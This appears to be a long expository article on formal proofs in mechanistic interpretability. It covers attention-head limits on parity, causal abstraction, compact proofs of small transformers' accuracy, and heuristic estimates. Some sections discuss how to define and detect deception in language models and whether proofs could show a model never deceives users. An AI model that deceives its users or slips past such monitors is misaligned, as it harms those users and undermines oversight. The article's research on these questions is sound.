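The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single attention head can't compute it. To see why, consider a layer whose input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, followed by a fixed symbol, and whose output is taken at that symbol. The head gives each position a positive weight and computes a weighted average of the positions' values. Its contribution to the layer's output is a fraction N/D, where D is the sum of the weights and N is the sum of the weights times the values. The layer outputs 1 if N/D is above some threshold t, or equivalently if N − tD > 0.

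The head treats each position separately, so every term in N and D depends on at most one bit, and N − tD has the form p(x₁) + q(x₂). To compute XOR, p(0) + q(1) and p(1) + q(0) would both have to be positive, while p(0) + q(0) and p(1) + q(1) would both have to be zero or less. But each of these pairs adds up to p(0) + p(1) + q(0) + q(1), which can't be both positive and at most zero. Lean needs one line for this argument:

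```lean
theorem no_xor (p q : Bool → ℝ)
    (h01 : 0 < p false + q true) (h10 : 0 < p true + q false)
    (h00 : p false + q false ≤ 0) (h11 : p true + q true ≤ 0) :
    False := by
  linarith
```

`Bool` is a type with two members, `true` and `false`. `linarith` tries to reach a contradiction by adding up inequalities. A full formalization would also define attention heads and derive p and q from them.

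*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends the argument to any number of heads. It uses parity, a generalization of XOR that is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. With k heads, we multiply through by all k denominators. Every term is then a product of k factors that each depend on at most one bit, so it depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits. If we add the results for all inputs with odd parity and subtract those for even parity, every such term cancels, which leads to the same contradiction. So k heads can't compute the parity of k + 1 bits, regardless of the layer's width or arithmetic precision.

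They also show that k heads are enough for k bits. For XOR, let c be the number of ones in the input. Two heads can produce the score

$$\frac{70}{c+2}-\frac{30}{c+1}-8,$$

where each fraction comes from one head and the 8 is the threshold. The score is −3 for c = 0, 1/3 for c = 1 and −1/2 for c = 2, so it is positive exactly when XOR is 1.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) covers every function that depends only on how many of its n input bits are 1. Such a function needs one attention head for each time its output changes as that count rises from 0 to n. With five bits, "at least three are 1" changes once and needs one head, while "exactly three are 1" changes twice and needs two. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all functions of n bits need far more, at least roughly 2ⁿ/n² heads.

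The question arose from a one-layer model that had learned modular addition. Parity was barely readable from the output of any single head but almost perfectly readable from all the heads together. The theorem may explain why, and it could save a researcher from searching for a single head that computes parity. But it describes only what one layer can represent. A three-head layer trained on three-bit parity might still fail to learn it, and adding a second layer would change the number of heads needed.

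### An open Lean library for interpretability theory

Karthik Viswanathan leads a project to collect theorems like these in an open Lean library, a "mechanistic interpretability dojo". According to the project's page on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, the work was to run from August to November 2026. AI agents would propose theorems and prove them in Lean, starting with how many attention heads a transformer needs to compute a Boolean function. The team would then add feed-forward networks, the other main component of a transformer, and try to combine the results into theorems about many layers. The team also promised to release open-source software for coordinating the agents and an account of what worked. The project received $17,800 from the launch round of the funding platform grantmaking.ai and $1,920 from BlueDot for AI subscriptions.

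The October paper on head counts shows how this can work. The team put considerable effort into writing down the question and the exact model, then had a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol work on them alone. The agent spent about nine and a half hours finding theorems and proving them in ordinary language. It later formalized the core results in 22 minutes when asked. A Lean expert compared the formal statements with the paper's claims, and people reorganized the code so that others could reuse it.

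People also had to ask for one of the more interesting results. The agent had proved that a function needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree, which is the lowest degree of a polynomial that is positive exactly where the function equals 1. The researchers asked whether this bound could be too low. In a separate search, an agent found a 128-bit function that needs more heads than its threshold degree. After more prompting, it found a ten-bit function with threshold degree 2 that needs at least three heads.

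Viswanathan foresaw several ways the project could fail. The research might be too hard for current AI systems, or the agents might need so much expert steering that they saved no work. Theorems about single components might also be hard to combine cleanly once feed-forward networks and more layers are added, which would leave some verified results but no useful general theory. This last risk seems the most serious, because the published theorems depend on the layer's score being a sum of fractions, and a feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function to the heads' output, which generally destroys that form.

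Others are also writing definitions. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracking how data flows through applications built on language models, has its own Lean model of attention heads, with the normalization and multiple layers that the head-count papers leave out. The paper's results take 2,266 lines on top of mathlib. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) formalizes its two central theorems and proposes that theoretical papers on simple models should increasingly come with Lean proofs. If that happens without a shared library, "attention head" will have the same problem as `IsEven` and `Even`, but with many more definitions.

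### Claims about one set of weights

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for defining, running and verifying particular networks in Lean. It is meant to close an easily overlooked gap between the network a theorem describes, which may compute with exact real numbers, and the network people run, which rounds its results and uses code optimized for graphics chips. Anyone stating a formal claim has to specify which of the two networks it is about.

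It is harder to say what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Very different algorithms can give the same outputs, so comparing outputs isn't enough. The best-developed proposal is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents as a foundation for the field. It requires that changing an intermediate result have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

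Their example is a network that sees two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. In a simplified version, a triangle is 0, a square is 1 and a pentagon is 2, and the input is four numbers a, b, c and d. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Set Y₁ to "same" if a = b, and to "different" otherwise.
2. Set Y₂ to "same" if c = d, and to "different" otherwise.
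3. Answer yes if Y₁ = Y₂, and no otherwise.

The network has four neurons, with activations max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d) and max(0, d − c). The first two add up to u = |a − b| and the others to v = |c − d|. The network then computes

$$s = |u - v| - 0.9\,(u+v)$$

and answers no if s is positive. If both pairs match, s = 0. If exactly one pair differs, s is a tenth of the difference, and if both differ, s is negative. The network is therefore always right, but that doesn't show that it works by the three steps above.

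We can test the claim that the first two neurons hold Y₁ by copying their activations from one run of the network into another, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. On (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the activations are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the network answers no. On (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first two neurons have activations 1 and 0. Copying these into the first run changes its activations to 1, 0, 0, 1, so s = −1.8 and the answer changes to yes. In the algorithm, copying Y₁ = "different" between the same inputs makes both pairs different, so its answer also changes to yes.

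Causal abstraction requires agreement for every such intervention i:

$$\tau(N_i) = P_{\omega(i)}.$$

Here N_i is the full state of the network after the intervention, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and P_ω(i) is the resulting state of the algorithm. The function τ translates activations into the algorithm's terms, for instance by turning (0, 0) into "same" and anything else into "different". There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose one input to run, one to copy Y₁ from and one to copy Y₂ from. A computer can check them all, as Geiger and colleagues did for their version of the network, and in Lean such a check would be a proof.

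The test can also show that a claim is wrong. Suppose a researcher thought the first neuron alone held Y₁. If the copied input has a triangle followed by a square, that neuron is 0 even though the shapes differ, so copying it can leave the network behaving as if they matched. The network and the algorithm would then agree on only two thirds of all pairs of inputs. This fraction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that 100% means the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score means it is an approximate one.

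A formal claim that a network carries out an algorithm means very little unless it specifies which translations τ are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if τ may be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, a complicated enough τ can do the computation itself, which is then attributed to the network. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

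### The ICML 2025 axioms

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues that interchange interventions are an incomplete test. In practice, researchers compare only the final answers, so an interpretation could score well even if its intermediate steps don't match the network's. The paper treats the interpretation as a program and splits the network into steps t₁, …, t_m and the program into matching steps h₁, …, h_m. Each step needs a function αᵢ that translates activations into the program's symbols, and a function γᵢ that translates symbols back into activations. In the example with shapes, γ could turn "different" into the activations (1, 0).

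A valid interpretation has to pass four comparisons at each step:

| | Compare the symbols at that step | Put the result back into the network and compare final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program from the beginning | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| Run only one step of the program, starting from the network's own activations | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

Each comparison may fail with probability at most ε when somebody draws an input x from a chosen distribution. Axiom 1, for instance, says that

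$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i \cdots t_1(x)) = h_i \cdots h_1(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Testing the steps separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time, the whole program could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues apply the axioms to a published interpretation of a network that does modular addition and to their own interpretation of a small transformer they trained. The transformer determines with 99.76% accuracy whether ten conditions on five variables, such as "x is true or y is false", can all hold at once. According to their interpretation, the first layer identifies the conditions and the second checks them under different assignments of true and false. They present evidence that both interpretations satisfy the axioms.

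That evidence is statistical. If 1,000 random inputs produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lean could express the axioms, because they are exact statements, but it would accept only a proof. For a small network one can check every input, and researchers have also proved bounds on the performance of some small networks without checking every input. Language models pose a further problem, because nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary English text. An exact statement about a model's behavior on such text therefore has to be about a fixed collection of texts, and anything beyond that collection is an estimate.

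Palumbo and colleagues don't try to formalize the requirement that a human can understand the program. They consider this requirement subjective and dependent on the field. A program with a million unexplained steps could satisfy all four axioms.

### Claims about meaning

Researchers often read features off a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a small number of active features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formal condition for such a network to be faithful. For every list of activations h in some region, no rebuilt number may differ from the original by more than δ:

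$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

The region covers the changes in a sentence's activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. For an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, verification software could typically prove the claim with δ below 1. This bound isn't especially tight, since synonyms can change the activations by about as much, and the bounds for later layers were looser. Retraining the autoencoder to make verification easier reduced the provable δ by about 90% in one layer.

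People who use these features mostly care about their labels, which the condition does not include. A language model writes each label by summarizing texts that activate the feature. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the labels of a sentence's strongest features are about cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight paraphrase they are about workplace culture. In GPT-2's original autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place on average. Some of this change comes from GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next word also changed in 21% of these cases. But even after the retraining, only two or three of the 20 features provably stayed in place when a word was replaced with a synonym. A proof about the autoencoder's arithmetic can therefore hold even when the labels are unreliable.

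*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives conditions for activations to represent a property, much like those for the blue neuron. A simple classifier can detect the property from the activations, removing this information makes the model worse at its task, and changing the activations can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. These tests are sensible and each can be made precise, but they all take the property as given. That is no problem for "the word is blue", but to test for deception, someone first has to say which texts are deceptive.

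Defining deception as deliberately causing somebody to believe something false leaves "deliberately" and "believe" undefined. A formal version would have to define both, perhaps for language models as well as for people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a good explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it. Somebody who needs a guarantee about a dangerous model requires more precision than somebody who wants a rough monitor. They conclude that interpretability is an empirical science, even though its objects are mathematical.

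The simplest reply is to define the concept by a labelled dataset. People mark each text in a fixed collection as deceptive or not, and the claim is that φ · h, the strength of the feature, is above a threshold for the deceptive texts and below it for the others, with at most 5% exceptions. This claim is exact, and a computer can check it. Later researchers can use the same dataset and know that they mean the same thing by "deceptive".

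However, the dataset defines deception only for the texts it contains. If every deceptive text in it includes a false statement, a feature that detects falsehood will pass the test, even though it responds to honest mistakes and misses true statements chosen to mislead. Researchers can add such cases to the dataset, but people want to know whether the feature will work in situations nobody thought of. No list of examples covers every possible case of deception in the way that Mathlib's one-line definition of `Even` covers every number.

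A researcher could also define the feature by its effects. Suppose a model sees a coloured card and has to report the colour to another player. The claim could be that adding φ to the activations raises the share of false reports from 2% to 60%. This is also exact, and it is closer to what people worry about because it concerns what the model does. But a direction that mixes up the names of colours would have the same effect. The researcher would have to rule this out with another test, such as adding φ and asking the model to name the colour when it has no reason to lie.

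Using both definitions is better than using either alone, because a feature for falsehood or for mixed-up colours would probably fail at least one of the tests. A library could then record that a direction separates a particular dataset and has a particular effect in a particular game, and leave the word "deception" to the accompanying text. Lean already treats names such as `IsEven` this way. People would still argue about whether the dataset and the game capture deception, but they would be arguing about precise definitions. The danger is that people will remember the name and forget the definition, as Meiburg feared with `greatestTwinPrime`.

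### Proofs as a filter for automated research

Even if only some of these claims can be proved, proofs may be especially valuable when AI systems do the research. Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026, has made this argument for the whole field of AI alignment, with the slogan "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". AI systems can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, but they make mistakes, so the main problem is to tell real progress from apparent progress. Researchers who go back and forth between proofs and experiments have two ways to catch false progress, because a theory can fail when its proof doesn't work or when an experiment contradicts it. They can therefore let AI systems do more of the work unsupervised.

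Resolution later announced $160 million in support for the plan from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, with $52 million of it depending on hiring and computing needs. The total is about 9,000 times what the Lean library received from grantmaking.ai, although Resolution's plans are much broader.

The work on head counts gives the argument some support. In small cases, the agent saw patterns that looked general, but it dropped several when exact checks produced counterexamples or it couldn't prove the remaining steps. It also repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and announced a new bound that was weaker than one it already had. Catching all this in a log of 949 tool calls would have been tedious, but because each final theorem had a Lean proof, people only had to check the statements.

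Resolution cautions that its theories and proofs will be about toy versions of the real problem, so another experiment could always add to the confidence that a formal proof gives. The slogan is therefore misleading if taken literally. A proof that one head can't compute XOR is worth any number of experiments, but a proof about a one-layer network may be weaker evidence that a large model doesn't deceive its users than a single good experiment on the model itself.

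Proving a theorem also doesn't show that it is relevant. Resolution acknowledges that research takes judgment about which theorems to prove, that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current AI systems are worse at this than the best human researchers. Choosing definitions is a large share of the work in interpretability, where many are still missing.

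## What has been proved about trained networks by understanding their mechanisms?

Anyone can prove how accurate a very small network is, without understanding it, by running it on every possible input. A compact proof reaches a similar conclusion with much less computation because it uses an explanation of the network's mechanism to avoid checking most inputs. If the explanation is poor, the proof's guarantee is still true but weak, so compact proofs can test explanations as well as networks.

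### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the idea on very simple transformers. They trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Training used fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

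The theorems all have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{score}(x, M(x))\big] \ge b,$$

where M is one particular trained network and 𝔼 is the average over all inputs x. The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b = 0.95 means that the network is right on at least 95% of inputs.

To prove such a theorem, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. They prove that for any network with this architecture, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network gives b, and the record of the run completes the proof. They measure the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

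The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the input 10, 50, 47, 49, the head gives about 76% of its attention to 50, 22% to 49, 2% to 47 and almost none to 10. It then raises each number's score as a possible answer roughly in proportion to the attention that number received, so 50 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

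### How the mechanism shortens the proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is m, and consider some wrong answer w. For each number t in the input, let a(t) be its attention before the head scales the total to 100%, and let v(t) be how much attending to t favours w over m. Let d be the contribution of the direct path. Leaving aside the small effects of order, the network prefers w to m by

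$$d + \frac{\sum_i a(t_i)\,v(t_i)}{\sum_i a(t_i)}.$$

The network is right if this is negative for every w. Since the denominator is positive, we can multiply through by it, as in the proof about XOR, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_i a(t_i)\,\big(v(t_i) + d\big) < 0.$$

This sum has one term for each number in the input. The functions a and d depend on the last number, so we keep that fixed along with the largest. If the network is right on 10, 50, 10, 49 and on 47, 50, 47, 49, then both sums are negative. Their average is exactly the sum for 10, 50, 47, 49, so that sum is negative and the network is right on that input too. With 50 and 49 fixed in these places, 50 checks therefore cover all 2,500 ways of filling the other two places with numbers below 50.

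This leaves the proof with three numbers to vary instead of four, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The guarantee falls to 95.3%, because the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and takes the worst case for some parts of the network separately.

A sub-cubic proof also uses the steepness of the attention. If every other number is well below the largest, the others get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, and the proof can treat them all like the worst one. The required gap varies but is usually between one and five, and the proof counts an input as wrong if another number is closer to the largest than that. More compressed versions of the proof replace the attention scores and the direct path with simple approximations.

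| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Attention is a weighted average, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also rises steeply with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Most compressed | The attention scores also follow nearly a single pattern | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last step saves almost nothing in a network this small, but it would matter more with a larger vocabulary. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found the same trade-off between short proofs and strong guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee, so the guarantee is a rough measure of how well the explanation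 fits.

The best evidence that understanding a network's mechanism helps with proofs comes from longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and took less than two minutes.

None of these are Lean proofs. The general theorems are ordinary written mathematics, some of it only sketched. The program runs on a computer that rounds its results, and Gross and colleagues leave accounting for the rounding errors to later work.

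### Why the guarantees get weaker

Every approximation leaves an error, and a proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine has to assume the worst case, in which n errors of size e add up to ne. Independent errors with random signs mostly cancel. The square of their total is ne² on average, so the total is typically about e√n.

Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and there are 100 errors of size 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1, so the proof fails. If they are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, and the chance that they overturn the lead is less than one in a million. With 10,000 errors of the same size, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is about 1. For n errors, the worst case overestimates the typical total by a factor of about √n, which gets larger as networks grow.

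Taking the worst case for each part of a network separately causes a similar problem. Suppose one part contributes +10 or −10 depending on the last number, and another part always contributes the opposite. The total is always 0, but the two worst cases add up to −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average contribution of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

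The attention scores show how fast worst cases can grow. They come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two patterns from each matrix, and the remainders looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise does little harm. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, which is the work a compact proof is supposed to avoid. Cheaper methods give these upper limits:

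| Method | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices completely | 1.85 |
| Multiply out only part of the product | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Work through the entries without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

With a limit of 97, the proof has to allow for an error as large as the difference between two numbers 14 apart. For this network, raising the limit from 5.67 to 97 cut the guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

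Gross and colleagues tested whether the remainders could be treated as random, which would let a proof use the typical error. They replaced the remainders with random numbers from the same distribution and got an error of about 1.31. The real error was about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders had some structure that nobody had noticed. That structure was harmless here, but a proof that assumed randomness would have been wrong.

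### Adding numbers on a clock

Attention-only networks lack the feed-forward layers that make up much of a real transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to one such layer. They trained 151 networks to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 = 2. Earlier researchers had found what goes into the layer and what comes out, but had confirmed it only by running the network on every input.

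Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each of its 512 neurons contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together they come close to

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\Big(0,\, \cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\big)\Big)\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, and each neuron supplies the value at one angle φ.

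The explanation gives an upper limit on the layer's error that holds for every input and takes about as long to calculate as reading the weights. In the main network, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on k, while the actual error was only 3–5%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits are more than ten times too high. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues couldn't find a fast way to prove how much.

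### Choosing between rival explanations

Compact proofs have been most informative where researchers disagreed. Two teams studied networks that learn to combine elements of a group, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. One team concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The other concluded that each neuron sorts the shuffles into sets called cosets, for instance by where one card ends up.

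In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the same kind of network and found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, much as the shuffles rearrange the cards, and the network has neurons for every pair of these vectors. If a network follows this pattern exactly, changing the input only relabels the answers, so a computer can check the network on a single input instead of all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

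Real networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads in the idealized network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
4. Count an input as proved correct if the lead is larger than the limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. The coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all of them. The new explanation gave a guarantee of 50.4% on average, in 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

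Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%. All 100 networks fitted both of the older descriptions, so those descriptions alone could have suggested that the same explanation worked for all of them.

Experiments had not exposed the problem. The team that proposed the coset explanation had supported it by intervening on the network's activations and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. In this case, the interventions couldn't distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one, while the proofs could at least confirm the right one.

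However, a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. The explanation here is partly right, because the neurons do sort shuffles into cosets. Somebody also has to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and a clumsy translation can make the guarantee useless. Similarly, a failed proof in Lean doesn't show that a theorem is false.

### Building a network that a solver can check

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, takes a different approach, which is to change the network until the proof becomes easy. It uses a solver, a program that searches for an input that violates a claim and either finds one or proves that none exists. The claims are about a circuit and a fixed list of inputs:

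- The circuit always makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the input never affect the choice.
- Removing any connection in the circuit changes the choice for at least one input.
- Small changes to the circuit's final activations never affect the choice.

All four claims held for two circuits in a network with about 8,000 weights, each tested on 128 inputs. One circuit matches a closing quotation mark, single or double, to the opening one, and the other does the same for two kinds of bracket.

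The next network was about the size of GPT-2 small and had 144 attention heads. Somani made it easier to check by removing the steps that rescale activations, and this barely affected its performance on ordinary text. Somani then looked for exact circuits without replacing any of the attention heads. One bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The next attempt was right on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 heads, so it hardly simplified the network. Ordinary attention also multiplies activations by one another, which produced equations that were very hard for the solver.

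Somani therefore replaced two attention heads with short programs that compute the attention pattern from the words and their positions. Further training adjusted only the weights that process the information these heads retrieve. In the final circuit for quotation marks, information passes from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one of the programmed heads to the output. All four claims hold on 1,280 prompts, and checking them took 67 seconds.

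The claim about small changes can be checked exactly. Let m be the lead of the right quotation mark, and let u and u′ be the lists of weights that turn the final activations into the scores of the two marks. If each activation can change by up to ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the differences between the lists, so the choice is safe exactly when

$$m > \varepsilon \sum_i |u_i - u'_i|.$$

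This is a worst-case sum like ne, but it adds no slack here because only one linear step remains and the claim covers every combination of changes, including the worst. The smallest safe ε across all prompts was 0.015, above the required 0.01.

Somani says that the proof covers the modified network and doesn't show that the original attention heads worked like the programs. Even in the modified network, removing both programmed heads leaves 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because another route through the network can do the same job. The connections are necessary within the circuit, but not for most of the network's answers. The solver also found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

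*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relies more on existing verification software. Its algorithms search image-recognition networks for circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. They can also guarantee agreement over a continuous range of values for the activations that replace the removed parts, so the result depends less on the choice of ablation method.

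### Can proof reach large networks?

The networks and sets of inputs in these experiments were small:

| Work | Network | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One attention head, about 8,300 weights | 16.8 million, or about 10³⁶ for lists of 20 numbers |
| Yip and colleagues | One layer of 512 neurons | 3,481 |
| Wu and colleagues | One hidden layer | 14,400 |
| Somani | About 8,000 weights | 128 for each task |
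| Somani | About the size of small GPT-2, modified | 1,280 |

A computer could have run the network on every input, except for the longer lists of numbers, but this wouldn't have covered Somani's continuous changes to activations.

Supporters of formal methods argue that the most important safety claims are about all inputs. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who searches for it may find it. Only a proof can rule out such an input. Supporters don't expect a proof that a large model is safe in general. Engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash either, but they can prove that a particular component never reads memory it shouldn't. A comparable result for a language model might be a proof that, on a specified set of inputs, one component never activates unless another does.

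Most objections to this approach concern the resources it requires. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that very few large software projects have been verified, and none compare to a large transformer. In a talk about *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), they list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. One source of this growth is that information can pass through each layer or skip it, so a network with 40 layers has 2⁴⁰ routes, about a trillion, and a proof can't consider each one separately.

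Gross and colleagues reply that proofs about networks are hard because networks are hard to understand, so proofs will get shorter as interpretability improves. The work on shuffles supports this, because a better explanation raised the guarantee from 0% to nearly 100% for many networks. But Gross and colleagues also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up across layers. In that case, someone could understand a network's algorithm perfectly and still have no short proof that it works. The network that finds the largest of four numbers suggests this can happen. Its mechanism is understood, but the guarantee was weak, mainly because nobody had a short proof that the leftovers were harmless.

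Better AI provers would help with only part of this. The talk suggests automating the proofs and mentions AlphaProof, and AI systems have since become far better at proving theorems. They might well find cleverer limits, like the one that reduced 43 to 5.67. But no prover can find a short proof if none exists, and for a large network even the shortest proof may need too much computation to be practical.

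Developers could also make networks easier to prove things about by training them to remove noise or by building in simpler parts, as Somani did. The guarantee would then apply to the modified network, which is enough if people use that one. So far this has worked for one narrow task in a network the size of a 2019 language model. Proof therefore looks realistic for small components and limited sets of inputs, but there is little sign that it could soon show that a large model never deceives its users, even with an exact definition of deception.

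Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their experiment, is trying to develop a rigorous way to make such estimates.

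## Can estimates from a network's structure replace proof?

Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians believe it because they know of no reason for one digit to turn up more often than another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, uses this example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* to explain why it doesn't expect proofs to work for large neural networks. A proof about π would have to rule out every hidden pattern in its digits, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. A proof about a network likewise has to allow for every way its parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. These interactions produce the worst-case errors that weakened the compact proofs.

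The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use heuristic explanations instead of proofs. A heuristic explanation is a formal account of the structure that people or programs have found so far. It treats everything else as random and gives a best guess on that basis. *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each true or false with equal probability, and we want to estimate how often "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as unrelated gives 1/16. Unlike a correctly proved result, this estimate has to be revised when someone notices that x₂ appears in both brackets. The formula only needs three variables to be true, so the new estimate is 1/8.

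Interpretability researchers already draw conclusions from a network's structure without proof. In one image-recognition network, a curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one, and the weights between them suggest that the first activates the second. A proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the effect. Researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one.

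ARC also tried the approach on the networks that find the largest of several numbers. Its estimator roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors that the proof bounds, and its estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proof's lower bound is. However, an estimate can be too high or too low if it leaves out some structure, whereas the true accuracy is never below the proof's bound.

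### Counting surprise

If explanations are always open to revision, researchers need to know how good the current one is. ARC's first answer was surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The score of an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

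The first part counts the facts the explanation relies on that could just as easily have been different. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. The two parts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee, but they have the same unit, so one can add them.

The Alignment Research Center demonstrates this on a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

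| What the explanation uses | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

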